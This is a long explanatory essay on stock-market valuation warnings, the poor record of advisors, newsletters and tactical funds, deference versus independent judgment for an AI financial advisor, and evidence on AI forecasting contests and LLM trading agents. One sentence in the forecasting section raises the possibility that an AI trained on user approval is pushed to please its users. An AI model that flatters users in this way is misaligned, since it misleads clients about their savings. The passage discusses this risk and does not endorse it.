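The latest warning, *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), published on the ECB's blog on August 17, argues that a correction in stock prices is likely even if investors are behaving rationally. While few companies use a new technology, its failure would hurt only those few, and investors can protect themselves by owning many others. As the whole economy adopts it, its failure would hurt nearly every company at once. Investors then demand a higher return for bearing that risk, which pushes prices down even if the technology succeeds. If investors are also overconfident, the fall can be sharper.

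Andersson and colleagues add that nobody can know the timing of a correction in advance, and that prices could be much higher even after one. Suppose an advisor warns of a correction when an index is at 100, and the index doubles to 200 before falling 30% to 140. The warning was right, but a client who waited in cash for the correction would still pay 40% more than on the day of the warning.

The post does give savers something they can act on. Households in the euro area hold about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through funds, and many may not realize how concentrated their money is. A client can check what their index fund owns and decide whether to spread the money more widely, without guessing when the correction will come.

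### The Bank of England and the AI boom

The Bank of England gave a similar warning in October 2025. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, said "a sudden correction could occur" if any of several risks materialized, according to Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't*. The committee thought American share prices were comparable to those at the peak of the dot-com bubble, and noted that the five largest companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500, more than at any time in the previous 50 years.

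The Bank's concerns differ from a saver's. Later that month, the Bank of England staff analysis *All chips in!* (2025) reported that companies closely tied to AI made up about 44% of the S&P 500's value. But the boom had until then relied mainly on shareholders' money instead of debt, so a fall in these shares would not necessarily severely harm the financial system. A fall that cost a client half their savings might therefore not worry the Bank much. The staff also acknowledged that share prices could prove too low if AI transformed the economy as some experts expected.

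Results since the warning have been mixed but mostly good for people who stayed invested. The S&P 500 fell about 9% between late January and late March 2026, then gained more than 15% by early May. Cambridge Associates' *Review of Market Performance FY 2026* (2026) describes American returns in the year to June as strong, though that year includes three months before the warning. A client waiting in cash had a brief chance to buy after the March fall, but only if they recognized it as the low. Because the warning gave no date, neither these gains nor a later crash would settle whether a client should have sold in October 2025.

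### A fund run on valuation warnings

Some people who issue valuation warnings also manage savers' money. One of them, John Hussman, has run the same American mutual fund since July 2000. Hussman Funds' *Hussman Strategic Market Cycle Fund* explains that the fund normally stays invested in shares that Hussman's firm likes. When valuations and market behavior look unfavorable, it hedges, for example by selling index futures, contracts that pay the seller if the index falls. When the fund is fully hedged, clients' returns depend mainly on whether the chosen shares do better than the index, rather than on whether the market rises or falls.

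This worked very well in 2008. InvestmentNews' *John Hussman* reported that the fund lost 9% that year, while the S&P 500 lost 37%.

According to figures in Zacks' *Hussman Strategic Market Cycle Fund* (2025), the fund lost 6% in the bear market from October 2007 to February 2009, and then 41% in the bull market that lasted until March 2021. A client who bought the fund in October 2007, almost the best time to heed a warning, had therefore lost about 45% by March 2021. From its launch to June 2025, the fund earned 0.77% a year, enough to turn $10,000 into about $12,100 over 25 years.

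Yearly returns from PortfoliosLab, a site that compares investments, show the pattern:

| Year | Hussman's fund | S&P 500, without dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −12.7% | +19.4% |
| 2018 | +8.8% | −6.2% |
| 2019 | −18.9% | +28.9% |
| 2020 | +14.5% | +16.3% |
| 2021 | −0.2% | +26.9% |
| 2022 | +17.3% | −19.4% |
| 2023 | −11.6% | +24.2% |
| 2024 | −7.0% | +23.3% |
| 2025 | +6.2% | +16.4% |

The fund gained in both years when the index fell. But over all nine years, $10,000 in the fund shrank to about $9,000, while the same amount in the index grew to about $30,600, even without dividends.

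Hussman's defense is better than these totals suggest. *(More) Roses Amid Garbage and Trap Doors* (Hussman, 2026) argues that clients should judge the fund as one part of a portfolio. By his calculation, an even split between the S&P 500 and his strategy has given the best return per unit of risk since 2019. The yearly figures fit this. From 2019 to 2025, an even split, rebalanced at the start of each year, would have returned an average of 8.4% a year with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. The index averaged 16.6%, but its standard deviation was also 16.6 points.

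So the fund has been reasonable insurance for people who kept owning the index, but a terrible replacement for it. Over those seven years, $10,000 became about $27,300 in the index, $17,400 in the even split and $9,500 in the fund alone, so a client who took the warnings most seriously and moved all their money did worst.

Hussman has also revised his method several times, most recently in 2026. He reports that the S&P 500's entire gain since 2021 came in the periods his current rules classify as favorable, about 19% of the total. But he chose those rules after seeing the gains, so the result has the same weakness as a CAPE rule fitted with hindsight. His September 2024 revision has been tested on later returns, and he describes the result as "essentially flat."

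His long-run forecasts are harder to dismiss. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Hussman as expecting "weak-to-dismal 10–12 year total returns" and deep losses at some point in the market cycle. The S&P 500 has gained a lot since then, but nobody can properly score that forecast before 2034.

### Funds that try to avoid the falls

One manager could be unlucky, but tactical allocation funds are a larger group. Their managers shift money between stocks, bonds and cash as their view of the market changes, and valuations are only one factor they consider.

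According to Morningstar's *Why Tactical-Allocation Funds Failed—Again*, these funds returned about 5.0% a year over 20 years, while a simple mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds returned 7.8%. At those rates, $10,000 grows to about $26,500 in the average tactical fund and $44,900 in the simple mix. The funds charged 1.4% a year on average, which could account for about half the gap. They didn't reduce risk either, as their returns were slightly more volatile than those of the simple mix over the last ten of those years.

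The managers' moves explain much of the rest. After stocks fell in 2022, the average fund cut stocks to about 40% of its assets and raised cash to nearly 29%, just before the market rebounded in 2023. The managers were most cautious shortly after the market's low, which is also when the ECB issued its warning of November 2022.

Leaving out defunct funds makes the typical record look better than it was. Of the 243 tactical funds in Morningstar's database, 126 no longer exist, and including them lowers the ten-year return from 4.3% to 3.8% a year.

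Morningstar's *They Came. They Saw. They Incinerated Half Their Funds' Potential Returns* measures the managers' decisions more directly. It calculates that the holdings of 34 tactical funds in April 2013 would have earned 4.6% a year over the next ten years if the managers had never traded again. The actual funds, including the 22 that closed along the way, earned 2.3% a year. Thirty of the 34 would have done better with no trading. The decade did favor inactivity, since investors who held on to their American stocks did well and even the 60/40 mix would have earned more without its routine rebalancing, but clients were paying these managers to avoid trades that lowered returns.

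A few funds have done well. Morningstar singles out Columbia Thermostat, which automatically adjusts its share in stocks as valuations change. This is the most relevant exception because its trades rely on the same information as a valuation warning. But it was chosen after the fact from 243 funds, and a client would have needed to know in advance to buy it.

Clients probably could not have picked the better funds from past returns. In ThinkAdvisor's *Tactical Funds Fumbling Their Chance to Shine This Year* (2022), the Morningstar columnist John Rekenthaler notes that the tactical funds with the best ten-year records before 2022 generally lost the most that year, while those with weaker records did best.

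Fund returns also don't reflect when clients buy and sell. Morningstar's *These 15 Funds Cost Investors Billions Over the Past Decade* ranks funds by the dollars their shareholders lost in the ten years to 2025, and seven of the worst 15 were funds that gain when prices fall. One of them, which aims for three times the opposite of the Nasdaq 100's daily return, cost its shareholders an estimated $12.5 billion. Clients withdrew money from it in 2018 and 2022, when the index fell, and added money in every other year. These funds are trading tools and would have lost money over the decade anyway, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a moderate warning. But they show that people who act on a fear of falling prices may pay for protection in years when they don't need it.

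### What advisors' clients earned

Most people who pay for advice get it from a personal advisor rather than a newsletter or a specialist fund. The best account data come from Canada, where Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero obtained records from two firms for *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2017). The records cover 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013, along with the personal investments of 3,276 of their advisors.

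Alpha is the return left over after accounting for the risks in a portfolio. Clients' alpha was close to zero before fees and about −3% a year after them. If a portfolio of similar risk earned 6% a year, $10,000 in it would grow to $17,900 in ten years, while a client earning 3% would have $13,400.

Advisors bought much the same expensive funds for themselves as they recommended to clients, and kept buying them after they left the industry. This suggests that they didn't recommend the funds just to earn commissions. They also chased returns. The average fund that an advisor bought personally ranked in the 63rd percentile for its performance over the previous year, and the average fund that a client bought ranked in the 60th. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that most of these advisors sincerely believed in bad strategies. Canadian financial firms helped to fund the research and could benefit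 from a finding that advisors are mistaken rather than greedy, though an alpha of −3% still reflects poorly on the industry.

Clients did follow this advice. When an advisor died, retired or quit, the firm usually moved all of their clients to one new advisor, so the clients had little say in the choice. Before the move, only about 1% of a client's purchases matched those of their future advisor in fund and timing. After the move, that share more than quadrupled. People seem to adopt their advisor's beliefs, whatever they are.

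The advisors in this study mostly bought what had recently gone up, which is the opposite of contrarian advice, so their clients' poor returns are not evidence against contrarian warnings. A well-timed warning might have helped those clients. The advisors also had their own money in the same investments and earned the same poor returns, so a shared stake, though a common reason to trust an advisor's warning, is not a good one.

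### Lower risk and less panic selling

A cautious client might accept a lower return in exchange for less worry. The newsletters' returns were steadier than the stock market's, but a fixed mix of stocks and cash was just as steady and returned more. Tactical funds didn't provide even that steadiness. Hussman's fund is the best case for paying for protection, but only for clients who also kept a large holding in the index.

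Advisors may do more good by getting people to invest at all. *Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2018) studies a 2001 Canadian rule that made it harder to work as an advisor everywhere except Quebec. The share of households with an advisor fell by about 4 percentage points relative to Quebec. The paper uses the changes in savings that followed to estimate the effect of having an advisor. It estimates that an advisor raises a household's chance of owning any stocks or mutual funds by 59 percentage points, with a wide margin of error, and the share of its money in risky assets by 30 points.

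If risky assets earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash, an advisor who persuades a household to move 30% of its money into them adds 1.5 points to its annual return. Advice in Canada cost between 2 and 3 points, so the average client still came out behind, even before counting the extra risk. With a fee of 0.5%, the same advice would have left clients about one point a year ahead.

Advisors also seem to have helped clients stay invested during the financial crisis. Clients who had been forced to switch to a new advisor before the crisis were 8 percentage points less likely to stay invested throughout it. Linnainmaa and colleagues attribute this to trust, which takes years to build. Staying invested helped clients because anyone who sold in early 2009 and stayed out missed the whole recovery. But these advisors helped by keeping clients in the market, and most valuation warnings encourage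 the opposite.

A risk statement might still help clients. A client who heard in 2007 that stocks could lose half their value might have been better prepared when it happened, and less likely to sell at the bottom. But the client might instead have sold at the first sign of trouble, or never invested at all. The Canadian records show what clients bought and sold but not what their advisors told them, so we can't use them to determine which response is more common.

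## What follows when experts forecast poorly

People who warn about the stock market have mostly failed to help the clients who listened. This record seems to support two opposite conclusions about what an AI advisor should do, both incomplete. One is that if the experts forecast poorly, the advisor has little reason to defer to them and may as well give its own opinion. The other is that if even the experts can't see what is coming, perhaps nobody can, and the advisor should say nothing.

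### The argument for speaking

Suppose an AI advisor thinks that stocks will do badly over the next decade, while most professionals expect them to do reasonably well. The argument for telling the client with $10,000 goes like this:

1. Experts forecast the stock market poorly.
2. Their consensus therefore deserves little deference.
3. The AI advisor's judgment differs from the consensus.
4. The advisor should therefore tell the client what it thinks.

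Evidence that experts forecast poorly extends well beyond finance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years and, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, analyzed more than 82,000 of their predictions. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. A review on the publisher's page at De Gruyter Brill says the experts did little better than chance, and only slightly better than people who followed the subject casually. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock calls political experts "pretty seriously overconfident."

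An overconfident expert can score badly despite having real knowledge. Suppose an expert gives one outcome 80% and the other two 10% each, and the favorite comes true half the time, which is much better than a one-in-three guess. A common scoring method adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The expert averages 0.76, while someone who knows nothing and gives each outcome a third scores 0.67. Had the expert given the favorite 50% and the others 25% each, the average would have been 0.63. An advisor who hears an overconfident forecast may therefore do better to repeat it with less confidence than to replace it with a different one.

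Experts can also forecast poorly on one kind of question and well on another. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. In a later reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and his co-authors call it surprising that specialists kept their lead on nuclear weapons even in 25-year forecasts. Likewise, a fund analyst who can't predict when the market will fall may predict quite reliably how much a portfolio's value will swing.

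The average of many experts' forecasts may be good even when each expert forecasts poorly. If 100 analysts each misjudge a company's annual profit by about $20 million, and their mistakes are unrelated, the average of their guesses will be off by only about $2 million. Real analysts read the same reports and make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two analysts' errors is 0.25, the average will be off by about $10 million, which is still half a typical analyst's error, and asking another thousand analysts would hardly improve it. But averaging can't create knowledge that nobody has, and the newsletters that Graham and Harvey studied did worse than a fixed mix of stocks and cash even when their recommendations were combined.

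An advisor who makes a timing call has to beat the market price as well as the experts' forecasts. When an analyst discovers something useful, someone trades on it, and the price moves until the discovery is worth little. So analysts fail to predict prices partly because prices already reflect so much information, and their failure doesn't show that the market is easy to beat.

The argument also needs a premise that it doesn't state, which is that the AI's judgment adds information. A different opinion may just be a different mistake. Suppose the professionals expect stocks to return 6% a year over the next decade, and their forecasts typically miss by 4 percentage points. The AI advisor expects 3% and typically misses by 5. If neither leans consistently high or low, the most accurate combination gives the AI's estimate this share of the weight:

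weight on the AI = (C² − rCA) ÷ (C² + A² − 2rCA)

C is the typical error of the consensus (4), A is the typical error of the AI (5), and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.3, the AI gets about a third of the weight. The combined estimate is 5%, with a typical error of about 3.5 points, so an AI that is less accurate than the professionals can still improve the forecast. If r is 0.8, the AI gets no weight, and the advisor should report 6%. A language model that learned about markets largely from what analysts wrote probably shares many of their mistakes. Only testing can show whether it adds anything, and the answer may differ by subject.

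Even in the favorable case, any estimate the AI gives the client should be 5%, not its original 3%. Whether the AI should volunteer a better estimate also depends on what the client would do with it.

### The argument for silence

The opposite argument is that nobody can predict what stocks will do, so an advisor who offers a view is pretending to know something and should answer only the question about fees.

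This is a good argument against timing calls, but it leaves out the client's own forecast, and anyone who puts money into stocks is relying on one. Suppose the client needs the $10,000 for a house deposit in a year and thinks there is only a 2% chance that stocks will be down by then. The S&P 500 fell in two of the nine years from 2017 to 2025, which were good years for stocks overall, so 2% is much too low. The advisor can correct the client's base rate without knowing how stocks will do next year.

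If nobody can foresee the market, the client can't either, and a client who feels certain may need to hear that. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who studied when to trust professional intuition, point out that confidence often comes from how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. Someone who reads ten articles about the AI boom, all based on the same two company announcements, will probably feel surer after the tenth than after the first, despite having learned almost nothing more.

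A rule that AI advisors stay silent where experts forecast poorly would, if applied consistently, also forbid reassurance. "Stocks always come back" is a forecast too, and an advisor that may not say a crash is coming shouldn't say that one would soon be over.

An advisor can speak without insisting that it is right. *Humble Superintelligence* (Schwitzgebel 2026) makes this point about AI systems far more powerful than today's. A professor who teaches Kant knows much more than the undergraduates, but can still allow that a student may be right about a passage and present both sides of a dispute fairly. The comparison works well for the gap between Vanguard's long-run estimate and Leger's, where informed people disagree. It works less well for the client who thinks stocks almost never fall, because presenting both sides would give equal time to a plain mistake.

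### Why forecasts fail

Both arguments treat poor forecasting as a single condition, but it has several causes, and only some of them leave room for a better forecaster. Although Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment and Klein admired the intuition of firefighters and nurses, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A nurse who senses that a baby is falling ill meets both conditions, while someone who senses that a share is about to rise probably meets neither. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count Kahneman and Klein among researchers who have come to agree since the 1990s that expertise "emerges only under specifiable conditions."

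One reason experts forecast poorly is that some outcomes are close to random. Kahneman and Klein ask what the twentieth century would have looked like if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The chance of that was about one in eight, and nobody at the time could have predicted the result. A better forecaster can't predict such outcomes either, but may still get the odds right, much as good poker players lose many hands but know which bets are worth making.

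Feedback may also come too rarely or too slowly to learn from. Someone who forecasts ten-year stock returns will see results for only about four separate decades in a 40-year career. Researchers who study such forecasts face the same delay, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results. Finance professionals do get plenty of feedback on short-term work, but Kahneman and Klein suspect that success there makes them too confident about the long term.

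A statistical model could help here if there are patterns to find, because it can study every past case at once and weigh them all the same way. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared simple formulas with professionals' judgment. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. But the formulas were based on many similar patients. The American stock market has had only about fourteen separate decades since the early 1880s, so a model would be short of data too.

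Sometimes experts could forecast better but have little reason to. A television pundit who says that things will probably stay about the same is unlikely to be invited back. According to a description of Tetlock's book on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, the forecasters with the biggest media profiles were especially bad. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review for investors, adds that experts who stuck rigidly to one big theory predicted too much change and were less accurate than more self-critical ones. Better forecasting helps a great deal in such cases, and the experts themselves may provide it once someone tracks their accuracy. Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, and he told Knowledge at Wharton that they showed talent could be spotted and cultivated in ways that earlier work had missed. The best performers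 became known as superforecasters. An AI advisor doesn't need airtime, but if its developer trains it on users' approval, it has a different incentive to please.

The last cause, competition, makes markets unusual. If investors knew that stocks always rose in January, they would buy in December, and the January rise would disappear. A market forecast that people believe changes the price, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the weather. A better forecaster can profit only until others learn the same thing, and an AI advisor with millions of users would have very little time. If it told them all to sell, the first few might get a good price, but the rest would get less because the advice had made the price fall.

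All four causes affect the stock market, so it's a poor guide to how much an AI could add elsewhere. Where experts fail mainly because of their incentives, an independent judgment may be worth a lot.

### Deference and independent judgment

Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, has made one of the strongest cases for deferring to the consensus. Suppose you think a claim is 80% likely, and an equally well-informed friend says 40%. A stranger who trusted you both equally would settle on about 60%. Lewis argues that you should do the same, because an opinion isn't more likely to be right just because it's yours. He thinks that if experts know much more than you, you should move nearly all the way to their view, and that if they are badly split, you shouldn't be confident in any answer.

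Lewis argues that it isn't enough to point out that experts are biased or often wrong. Critics must also show that they do better, and whatever misleads professional economists may mislead amateurs just as much. He thinks even contrarians with good reputations are wrong more often than not, though they are right more often than chance would suggest.

Lewis distinguishes the probability that your own reading of the evidence suggests from the one you settle on after taking account of everyone else's. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred, since a researcher can work on an idea that they think has a 10% chance of being right. An AI advisor could keep both probabilities. Someone looking for new ideas might want the advisor's own reading, while a client with savings at stake needs the probability that takes everyone else into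 account.

The best-known case for independent judgment comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017) argues that how far to defer should depend on what insiders gain by being right. A person might well find a $20 bill on a quiet street, but someone who thinks they see one that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours should doubt their eyes, because someone would have picked it up by then. For the same reason, Yudkowsky accepts the prices of heavily traded stocks as if they were his own beliefs.

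Yudkowsky's main example of the opposite case is the Bank of Japan. He believed, from reading the economist and blogger Scott Sumner among others, that the Bank was creating far too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who spotted the mistake couldn't profit by correcting it, so the mistake could last for years. Aaronson accepts this reasoning in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He writes that contrarians have a chance where bad incentives stop an institution from adopting sensible policies, even when many of its own experts might know better.

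The evidence for the example is weaker than the reasoning. Yudkowsky reports that real growth jumped to 2.3% right after the Bank changed course in 2013, but it averaged only about 1% a year from then until 2017, and inflation stayed low. Sumner still thinks the new policy helped, but he thinks Yudkowsky's figure of trillions of dollars in lost growth is too high. Yudkowsky may have picked the right economist to believe and still have badly overestimated what was at stake. Outsiders can easily make this mistake, and an AI advisor could too.

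Yudkowsky's best reply to Lewis is that strong deference ignores evidence. Most people who think they forecast unusually well are wrong, but someone with a thousand scored forecasts shouldn't rate themselves as an average member of that group. Lewis could accept this, since he asks contrarians to show a good record. The two are close on the client's question. Neither would want an AI advisor to second-guess the price of the S&P 500, and both could let it disagree with experts on subjects where its own record is better than theirs.

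An advisor also can't defer to a consensus where none exists. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months to discuss the question and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's forecasts much. An advisor that deferred to one group would be contrarian relative to the other. It would do better to report both forecasts and say who made them.

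### When most forecasters expected too little

Contrarians can be bolder than the consensus, although market warnings make it easy to assume they are the cautious ones. Most recent forecasts of AI progress, for example, were too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

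Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and he was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists. The best score had reached 94% by September.

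Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so it is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts improved. Forecasters have a much better chance to learn from AI benchmarks because results arrive within months and, unlike in a market, people acting on a forecast don't cancel it out.

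An AI advisor that shifted every expert forecast toward caution would have made these forecasts worse. What counts as caution also depends on who is asking. A forecast of faster AI progress is a warning to someone about to spend four years training as a programmer but good news to an investor in AI companies.

Contrarians who expected less of AI have forecast badly. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company." Meta's revenue grew by 22% the next year, to $201 billion, and its profit grew by 20%.

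Forecasts bolder than the consensus were more accurate, though the boldest predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superhuman ability within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that rate, progress predicted to take 12 months takes 16. Todd still ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

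The size of the experts' error depends on which experts you ask. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a separate survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. That forecast was higher than the score most of Todd's panel expected by the end of 2026. Respondents were also fairly close on most other benchmarks, though they underestimated one by 20 percentage points. An advisor that says experts' forecasts were too slow should be able to specify which experts it means.

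An AI advisor may be right to correct for these errors by expecting faster progress than the consensus, but the evidence for doing so is weaker than it looks from the number of missed forecasts. The misses cover 18 months and largely reflect one trend, so they are closer to one miss than to a dozen. The correction also doesn't apply to every question about AI. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

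## How well AI systems forecast, warn and advise

An AI that forecasts elections well may forecast share prices badly, so we need a separate record of its performance on each subject. Researchers have compiled several such records, using methods that range from public forecasting contests to experiments with fictional clients. Many cover models far less advanced than the ones people consult today.

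### Events over the next few months

The forecasting site Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that on questions from May to August 2026, the professionals won by only 0.26 points per question. The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever then happened, roughly like this:

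bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave an event a 60% chance and it happened, the bots would score about −20 for a forecast of 49% and about −0.3 for a forecast of 59.8%. The bots had been falling further behind until the second quarter of 2025, when they averaged −20. They then caught up in about a year, with almost all of the improvement coming by spring 2026, when they scored −1.25.

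A gap of 0.26 points could easily be luck, but the teams may still differ in skill. For the spring contest, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to +2.4, which fits a modest lead for either side. A client also talks to one AI, not to a team of the ten best. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A larger team didn't help either, as all 274 bots together scored −12.

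The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. On August 20, a bot was in first place and two more were in fourth and fifth (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close.

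ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time.

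Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* describes a case in which superforecasters barely changed their forecast after striking news, because the Federal Reserve had given no signal, and turned out to be right. The company argues that an AI anchored to market prices can't keep its forecast steady in this way, because the forecast will move whenever the market does.

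Good Judgment's objection is important for contrarian warnings, even though Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest and its remark that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin" doesn't fit the 2026 contests. A bot that copies the odds from a prediction market will be about as accurate as the market, and a client who wants to know the odds could safely use it. But its forecasts would contain nothing that the market had missed. Finding out whether a bot adds anything would require scoring it on the questions where it disagrees with the market.

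These contests also cover short periods. In spring, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Longer-range forecasts are much harder to check. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked an AI forecasting service how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it estimated 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival service estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but forecasters who read the same articles will often agree, and nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right.

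### Hurricanes and share prices

AI has a much clearer record in hurricane forecasting, where anyone can check a five-day forecast within the week. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, according to Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did. The model is a specialized weather model rather than a chatbot, but an AI advisor can look up its forecast and pass it on.

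Nothing comparable exists for the stock market, although some results may seem comparable. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Yahoo Finance price data, and many AI systems now do as well as superforecasters on questions of that general type. Suppose a question asks whether a share will be worth more in a month, and shares rise in 55% of months. A forecaster who always answers 55% will be well calibrated, and may match the superforecasters, without being able to tell which months will be bad.

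Alexander met the founder of an AI forecasting company who said the company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio. Such a portfolio balances bets on some shares with bets against others, so its value depends little on whether the whole market rises or falls. If the claim is true, the AI is good at telling which companies will do better than others, but that wouldn't help an advisor tell a client when to get out of stocks. Alexander believes the founder but allows that the result could be luck. The example may also be unrepresentative, because founders whose AI lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences.

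Hedge funds have a longer record with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares funds that used AI with other funds from the same managers. The AI funds earned about 0.35 percentage points more a month, or roughly 4 points a year. But their advantage faded after 2017, even for early adopters, as we would expect if competitors had learned to find the same opportunities. This was about five years before ChatGPT appeared, so an AI advisor today would be entering a market where machines have long traded against each other.

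### Two AI traders over twenty years

Several papers have reported impressive profits from trading programs that run on language models. Most of the tests covered less than two years, and one covered only three stocks over three months. Researchers often chose companies they already knew had done well, such as Tesla and Amazon.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding test, FINSABER, and applies it to two of these programs, FinMem and FinAgent. Each program uses data such as news, company filings and share prices to decide every day whether to buy, sell or hold a particular stock.

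Li and colleagues first retested FinMem on the six months from October 2022, a period in which it had looked good. Its developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla. In the new test, it gained 20% when it ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 5% when it ran on the larger GPT-4o. This was still a success, since Tesla's shares lost 20% over the same period. But on Microsoft, the two versions returned −7% and 13%, while simply holding the shares returned 21%.

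The main test ran from 2004 to 2024. To avoid favoring known winners, Li and colleagues drew stocks from the S&P 500's members at the start of each test period, including companies that were later delisted. With randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. ARIMA, a decades-old statistical method that extrapolates from past prices, earned 6.9%.

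FinAgent did better with stocks that had recently risen, earning 14.0% a year against 9.9% for holding them. This was the best result for either program and might reflect some ability to profit from trends. But FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was much lower than for buying and holding, which suggests that a few large gains raised its average return. A trader with no skill would have done as well, adjusted for market risk, about a third of the time.

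Li and colleagues also compared Sharpe ratios in very good and very bad years:

| Strategy | Years when the S&P 500 rose 20% or more | Years when it fell 20% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Both programs were too cautious when prices rose and too bold when they fell, the opposite of what a client would want from a timing call. The missed gains come from several good years, but the evidence that the programs were too bold is thinner because the heavy losses come from one crash, in 2008. No other year between 2004 and 2023 clearly meets the definition of a bad year, since the fall in 2022 came just short of 20%.

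Tests on past prices also have a problem specific to language models, which may have been trained on text about what happened next. Suppose a researcher in 2024 tells a model that the date is February 2020 and asks whether to hold stocks. The model's training text includes thousands of articles about the crash of March 2020 and the recovery, so it can recommend selling now and buying back in late March without any ability to forecast. Leaving later news out of the prompt doesn't solve this, because the information is already in the model. Removing dates and company names helps, but the model may still recognize the period from the events.

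With this kind of leakage, a good result on past data is almost no evidence of skill, though a bad result is more informative. Li and colleagues point out that any leakage should have helped FinMem and FinAgent, yet both systems did worse than the market. Both also lost heavily in the 2008 crash, even though their training text almost certainly covered it in detail.

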